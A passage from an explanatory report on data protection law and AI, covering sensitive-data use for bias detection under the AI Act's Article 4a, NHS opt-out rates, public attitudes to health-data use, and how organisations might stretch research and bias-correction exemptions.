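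Organisations that represent affected groups have mostly stressed the dangers. The disability organisation EDF objects to the use of sensitive data without consent and argues that the bias-detection rule treats more data processing as the solution to discrimination. It wants disabled people to help shape the technology on fair terms. It also cites a warning from the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions that the approach could normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data.

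The case of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, supports the opposite view. DUO held no data on students' migration background, which protected the agency from scrutiny more than it protected the students.

In a bias test, unlike in most research, each minority patient who declines makes the test less able to protect others in their group. This gives the group a shared interest in the test, which strengthens the hospital's obligation to act on the result but does not make any member's fear unreasonable. An organisation that uses people's ethnicity to find a fault and then keeps the faulty system, as some British police forces lobbied to do with face recognition, has taken the data under false pretences.

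### How many people in England have opted out

The clearest evidence of what people do, rather than what they tell pollsters, comes from England. Since 2018, patients have been able to use the national data opt-out to stop the NHS from using their confidential records for research and planning. In May 2021 the government announced a central database of coded GP records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June 2021.

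| Date | Share of patients opted out | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2.2% | Dispute over care.data, an earlier plan for a national database |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Government had just announced the GP database |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | First deadline for opting out had passed |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% | Surge had levelled off |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% | Media coverage of Palantir's work for the NHS |

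The 2016 figure comes from medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). In June 2021, 5.5% of women had opted out, compared with 4.4% of men. Local rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation.

Opt-outs rose again in 2026. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a ministerial letter reporting about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. The minister was worried by mistrust of Palantir, the US company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The rise is about 0.1% of the population, and the June 2021 surge was 22 times as large. But according to a government answer published by the UK Parliament, the national opt-out does not currently apply to the platform's products. People who opt out because they distrust Palantir therefore do not remove their records from its software.

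Tazare and colleagues illustrate how opt-outs could affect research with a study large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of people opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78%, and if 20% did, to 71%. At current opt-out rates, losing participants therefore has little effect. The greater danger is that people who opt out differ from the rest in ways that create false links between, say, anxiety and cancer. medConfidential replies that such harm is always hypothetical and that researchers would have publicised any real example. The challenge is fair, but a lack of examples proves little when the records of people who opted out are unavailable for comparison.

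### What people say when asked

Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026. Some 89% were comfortable with the use of their own health data, though 49% said it depended on the situation. Support varied with the purpose and the partner:

- 45% supported use for research, 43% for planning services, and 35% for developing AI and digital tools.
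- 47% supported NHS work with research organisations, 42% with drug companies, and 35% with technology companies.

The hospital plans to train a triage model with a software supplier, which combines the purpose and the type of partner that respondents supported least. Respondents from ethnic minorities were more supportive than others in several areas but also more likely to say they had opted out. They may value the uses and want control over them, although a survey of this size includes few people from any one minority.

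People's answers also depend on the details of the project. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, participants accepted an opt-out system for training AI to predict strokes if the research was transparent, brought clear health benefits and gave people enough opportunity to refuse. Most had experience of stroke, personally or through someone they knew. Canadians interviewed for *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data* discussed AI that would work out people's social circumstances from their medical records. Many wanted fully informed consent first, and most of those described an opt-in system.

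None of these surveys covers police files or chatbot conversations, so their results should not be applied to either. A patient who supports stroke research may not support letting a police force test software on custody photos.

### Between asking everyone and asking nobody

An opt-out keeps most records available and lets people who strongly object leave, but it is fair only if people know about it. In the tracker survey, 36% did not know they could opt out and 21% were unsure, so staying in is poor evidence that people agree. Another 27% believed they had opted out, although only 5.62% of patients in England have. If the survey is representative, roughly four in five people who think they have opted out are wrong.

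Such mistakes are easy to make in the English system. According to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*, the national opt-out does not cover the national register of cancers and rare diseases, which has a separate one. GP data also has its own opt-out, which only 3.3% of patients have, according to medConfidential's figures. *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice*, the report of an NHS public deliberation, calls the arrangements complex and potentially confusing.

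Broad consent means asking people once for permission to use their data in a whole area of research. In the EDPB's example, university hospitals ask again every five years and publish each project, which gives patients a real choice without writing to them about every study. Broad consent suits planned admissions better than emergencies, where a patient in pain can hardly weigh up a research programme. The hospital's data would also still have the consent bias described above.

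With data donation, people volunteer their information for a stated purpose, as 401 people did when they posed for the British face-recognition test. This is the most respectful way to obtain sensitive data. It can work well when a test needs only a few hundred people, but it works badly for measuring how a system treats a whole population. LinkedIn, for instance, has answers on race or ethnicity from only about 6% of its US members.

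Ethics review lets people with time to examine a project decide whether it should go ahead. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would let committees approve minimal-risk studies without consent and create a national authority for harder cases, similar to the access bodies the European Health Data Space will have. Ploug doubts that a committee can protect the values of people it has never met. A committee can judge whether data are secure and whether a study is worthwhile, but it cannot know which patients would object to its purpose.

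Panels of affected people can answer part of that objection. Members of the public helped approve projects in the programme behind Foresight, but this did not satisfy the GPs, who had not known that their patients' records were involved. For the triage model, a panel that included minority patients could decide how the hospital records ethnicity, who may see the data, and what miss rate would require the hospital to withdraw the model. The panel could not consent on behalf of every patient, so the hospital would still need an opt-out. If the hospital could overrule the panel, patients would still have no real say.

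## How can these exemptions be stretched, and what stops it?

A patient panel or an opt-out gives people a say in the project a hospital describes to them, but neither helps much if the project later grows. Each exemption depends on a few words, such as "research" or "strictly necessary", and the organisation that wants the data is usually the first to interpret them. The bias-detection and sandbox reuse rules have applied only since the summer of 2026, leaving little time for abuse, so the documented cases come from older rules.

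### Relabelling the project

The GDPR does not define scientific research, so a company can try to describe ordinary product training as research. The two English hospital projects used other labels similarly, "direct care" for Streams and COVID-19 research for Foresight.

A project can also begin as genuine research and change later. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies. The paper also quotes the view that technology companies now routinely make commercial use of datasets and models built by universities and non-profits. Anonymisation makes such reuse easy because the GDPR's purpose limits no longer apply once nobody can identify the people in the data.

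The main safeguards are the EDPB's list of six factors and the rule that the research presumption ends when the purpose stops being research. They depend on somebody checking, and they don't cover anonymous data.

### Moving test data into training

Article 59 of the AI Act expressly lets a developer train and test on the same records. Article 4a covers bias "detection and correction", and correcting a model often means retraining it, so test data can lawfully become training data. As a safeguard, *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "technical limitations on the re-use" of the data but does not specify which ones. A hospital could, for example, keep the test file on a machine that its training software cannot reach.

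This risk is still a prediction, but the incentive is clear. Our hospital group has only 50 seriously ill minority patients, and its triage model missed 9 of them. The obvious correction is to train the model on those 50 cases, but the hospital group would then need other patients to check whether the correction worked.

The hospital could train on 25 of the patients and test on the other 25. If the new model missed 5 of the 25 test patients, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 39%, which is too wide a range to show any improvement. Keeping training and test records separate is good for privacy and safety, but it means the hospital needs more minority patients' records.

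### Improving the product in the name of fairness

The AI Act does not define bias, so it is hard to say where correcting bias ends and improving a product begins. The disability organisation EDF predicted that companies would exploit this, and the EDPB and EDPS asked for a narrower rule "to avoid potential abuse", but none of them cited an actual case.

Suppose the hospital retrains its model with patients' ethnicity included. The miss rate falls from 18% to 12% for minority patients and from 8% to 6% for the majority. The gap narrows from 10 points to 6, but the model also improves for both groups, so the hospital could describe the same work as bias correction or as product development.

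The strict-necessity standard is supposed to separate the two. The hospital can test whether it needs ethnicity data by training a second version on the same records without it. If the gap narrows to 6 points again, the hospital did not need ethnicity for the correction. It would still have to justify using the health records, which are also sensitive data, and a general gain in accuracy does not count as a reason under Article 4a.

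### Judging necessity alone

Under Article 4a, as under the ordinary compatibility test, the organisation decides for itself whether its use of the data qualifies, without a regulator's prior approval. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the compatibility test for leaving controllers to apply criteria that are "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary".

The risk of an organisation making a mistaken or self-serving judgment is well documented under older rules. The Royal Free decided for itself how many records its safety test needed, and Germany's BKA chose its own legal basis for testing face recognition on police photos. As a safeguard, the organisation must be able to prove its case if an authority asks.

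### Deleting the data and keeping the model

Article 4a requires the organisation to delete the sensitive data, but not the model it retrained on them. This is intended, since a hospital that had to undo the retraining would have gained nothing from it.

A model trained with ethnicity labels may learn more than the correction. It might become able to infer ethnicity from other details in a record, and it would keep that ability after the hospital deleted the labels. If someone could extract personal data from the model, the GDPR would still apply to it, as the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 explains. If not, the deletion rule does not apply to the model.

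EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, lists incomplete erasure among the risks of AI. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is unclear when the law would require unlearning. *Position* (2025) raises the question of whether a provider that repairs faults in its training data under Article 10 of the AI Act must also remove the effect of those faults from models it has already trained.

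### Purpose limitation for trained models

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want the law to cover the trained model as well as the data. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict depression and anxiety from recorded speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings to improve diagnosis, and the researchers successfully anonymize both the dataset and the model.

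The hospital could then sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on calls to its hotline. Or it could give the insurer the anonymised recordings to train its own model. The GDPR would not prevent either transfer. It would apply once the insurer assessed a particular caller, but people who refuse the assessment may lose the chance to get insurance. The example is plausible, since heise's *AI models* mentions a company that offers employers software for recognising depressed job applicants by their voice.

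Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose one rule for models and one for datasets. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone training a model on a dataset would have to prove why it was originally collected, and keep to that purpose even if the data were anonymous. The proposal adds several duties:

1. Before training, the developer traces where the data came from. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this "backward accountability".
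2. The developer also assesses what other people could do with the model, including uses it does not intend.
3. If high-risk uses are possible, the developer registers the model with an authority, which lists it in a public database.
4. A developer that wants to publish a registered model for anyone to download waits for the authority's decision. The authority can insist on "hosted access", in which people send requests to the model over the internet while the developer keeps the model itself.

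The reasoning differs from that of the GDPR, which mainly protects the people in the data. A model trained on a thousand patients' voices can be used on a recording of anyone's voice. Those patients cannot consent for everyone else, so their permission does not settle whether an insurer should have the model.

### Objections to the proposal

The proposal is unclear about how closely a model's purpose must match the purpose for which the data were collected. Its definition for models limits them to the original purposes. Read literally, that would stop our hospital from building a triage model at all, because nurses collected the records to treat patients. Elsewhere Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier require only a "compatible" purpose. That is more workable, but it brings back the flexible test they criticise in the GDPR. A public register would at least let outsiders see how developers applied the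 test.

General-purpose models are even harder to limit by purpose. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers once needed labelled data for each task, so recordings of seizures went into models for detecting seizures. This gave people some protection against unexpected uses of their data. Developers train foundation models on many kinds of data before they have a specific task in mind, and adapt them later. A strict purpose rule would exclude many of these models, while a stated purpose as broad as "medical research" would leave them almost unrestricted.

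Someone would also have to enforce the limits after release. Model developers already publish terms that forbid harmful uses. But according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), no developer was known to have gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was clear. A legal duty would be stronger than a contract because an authority could impose fines, but an insurer that had built a downloaded model into a larger system would still be hard to detect. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recognise that developers can hardly recall a published model, so they suggest hosted access.

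A rule that requires hosted access to protect people from misuse of a model could expose more patients' data. A hospital that runs a triage model on its own computers can keep its patients' records in the building. If the developer keeps the model, the hospital has to send records out each time a nurse uses it.

Others may worry that the proposal would hold back research, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would leave research projects outside the AI Act's main duties and apply their limits once a model exists. They also expect volunteers to be more willing to share data if they can trust that it will be used only for the purpose they gave it for. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many more would take part.

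Existing law covers part of the problem. The AI Act treats recruitment tools and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, whatever their models were first built for. Under the GDPR, an employer or insurer also needs an exception to process a person's health data, and consent given under pressure is not valid. The proposal would let authorities act before the model reaches the insurer, so the case for it is strongest if they rarely enforce these rules.

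### Who checks the developer's judgment?

Several forms of oversight exist, and most of them start only if the developer takes the first step.

| Check | When it happens | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own record under Article 4a | When the work is planned | Use of sensitive data for bias work | Outsiders do not see it unless an authority asks |
| Sandbox supervision | Throughout the project | The developer applies and wins a place | Voluntary, with few sandboxes running |
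| Prior consultation with the data protection authority | Before the processing | The developer's impact assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce | A confident developer never has to ask |
| Public register of high-risk systems | Before the system goes on the market | The system's risk class | Developers have already used the data |
| Research ethics review | Before the research | Rules of the country, institution or funder | Routine product work usually falls outside it |

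Prior consultation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the organisation itself judges whether it has to consult. Under the GDPR, an organisation that plans to use sensitive data on a large scale must first assess the risks to the people concerned. If a high risk remains despite its precautions, it must consult the data protection authority, which normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more. But a hospital can decide that coded records and a locked room have reduced the risk enough, and then it has no duty to consult the authority.

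Register entries give the public a description of the finished system and its intended purpose, but not of every reuse of data behind it. They can still discourage careless claims. When the Commission proposed letting providers skip registration if they decided that a listed system was not high-risk, the EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without critical analysis. The same incentive exists under Article 4a, where an organisation's reasons for using sensitive data stay in its files.

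Ethics committees see projects early, but according to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier they often overlook what others might later do with a trained model. A committee could deal with this by asking researchers to state who will receive the model and on what terms.

Italy's research law gives the data protection authority 30 days after being notified to block a project, a step that Article 4a lacks. Requiring a similar notice for bias projects would help authorities decide which ones to check, but only if they had the staff to read the notices.

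### The record as the main evidence

Article 4a relies heavily on the developer's record, so changes to record-keeping rules matter. Pliauškaitė reports that Parliament adopted a package called Omnibus IV on 24 November 2026, and it now awaits the Council's approval. The GDPR exempts some companies from keeping records of processing, and the package would extend this exemption to companies with up to 1,000 employees. The exemption would not cover processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, or core activities that require a data protection officer.

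This should not remove the record for most bias work on health or ethnicity data. Even where the general duty does not apply, a company can use the data under Article 4a only if it has the written reasons. But a company may wrongly assume that it no longer has to write anything down, and an authority would then have little to inspect later.

A useful record would include which bias the hospital was looking for, what it had tried without ethnicity data, how many people's data it used, and when it would delete that data. An inspector could learn almost nothing from an entry that reads only "bias testing".

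### What authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models and algorithms developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about its use of face recognition and keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

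These cases concerned broken promises and missing permission, so they do not show how a regulator would treat a developer that relied on a public-interest exemption in good faith. They do show why having to delete a model is a stronger deterrent than having to delete a dataset, since a company that has finished training may no longer need the data but would lose its product along with the model.

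EU authorities can also order a company to delete a model, though the EDPB treats this as a last resort. They would have good reason to hesitate with safety-critical systems. If a hospital already relies on an unlawfully trained triage model, switching it off immediately could endanger patients. An authority could instead set a date by which the hospital must replace the model, and stop the supplier from selling it elsewhere in the meantime.

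European responses to the cases of reuse described so far were milder. The ICO settled for promises from the Royal Free, and the German commissioner took more than two years to answer the complaint about the BKA's test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say weak enforcement of data protection law is well documented. These two cases suggest that a developer who stretches an exemption may have years before a regulator objects, but they cannot prove that regulators generally lack staff or money.

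The UK regulator has also tried negotiating with the largest AI developers. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that on 8 October 2026 the regulator announced commitments from them to improve data protection, and published its expectations on matters such as transparency and lawful basis. Negotiation can change practices at several companies without years of litigation, but it is less likely to reach a small supplier that trains a triage model on one hospital's records.

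### When strict rules prevent a test

The opposite worry is that organisations will leave bias and safety faults undiscovered for fear of breaking data protection law. An organisation that misuses sensitive data risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maker of a dating app has no duty under Article 4a to look for bias, so a cautious lawyer may find it easiest to advise against looking.

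Fear of a fine can discourage providers of high-risk systems from testing for bias, but it will also give them a reason to test once their duties begin in December 2027 or later. Failing to examine a dataset for bias could then lead to a fine under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

There is little evidence that the law has stopped tests. The clearest example is the German sandbox trial of 2025, where the companies did no technical testing, probably partly because of legal doubt about test data. The early stage of their products may also have been a reason. Another example is the dating app Breeze, which had to prevent ethnic discrimination without using ethnicity data.

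The case of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, is weaker evidence that the GDPR prevents bias testing than it first appears. Its fraud checks were biased for over ten years, but the published audits don't show that the agency wanted to test its rules and held back because of the GDPR. It could get group totals from the national statistics office once it asked.

Harm from leaving a model untested is hard to document. Someone who learns that a hospital misused their records can complain, as Besendorf did about the police photo, but a patient whom an untested model wrongly rated as able to wait will probably never know that a test could have found the fault. The small number of known cases is therefore poor evidence that such harm is rare.

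Professionals also disagree about whether Article 4a has solved the problem. The IAPP reported that Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, said at a conference in June 2026 that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

### The missing joint guidelines

Clear official guidance could reduce both problems, because vague rules allow bold developers to go too far and discourage cautious ones from testing. The EDPB is preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act with the Commission's AI Office (EDPB, *109th Plenary meeting*), but their date has slipped repeatedly. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*) reported that the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*) reported that a draft for consultation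 would follow in the coming months. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

The IAPP reported in June that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said the planned guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could also let an organisation combine its GDPR impact assessment with the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some deployers.

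An example for Article 4a would be particularly useful if it showed how much evidence an organisation needs before it can reject a proxy or synthetic data. The hospital would also benefit from knowing whether it may repeat a bias test every year and whether an outside auditor may see the records. Until the guidelines appear, the hospital has to answer these questions itself and record its reasons.
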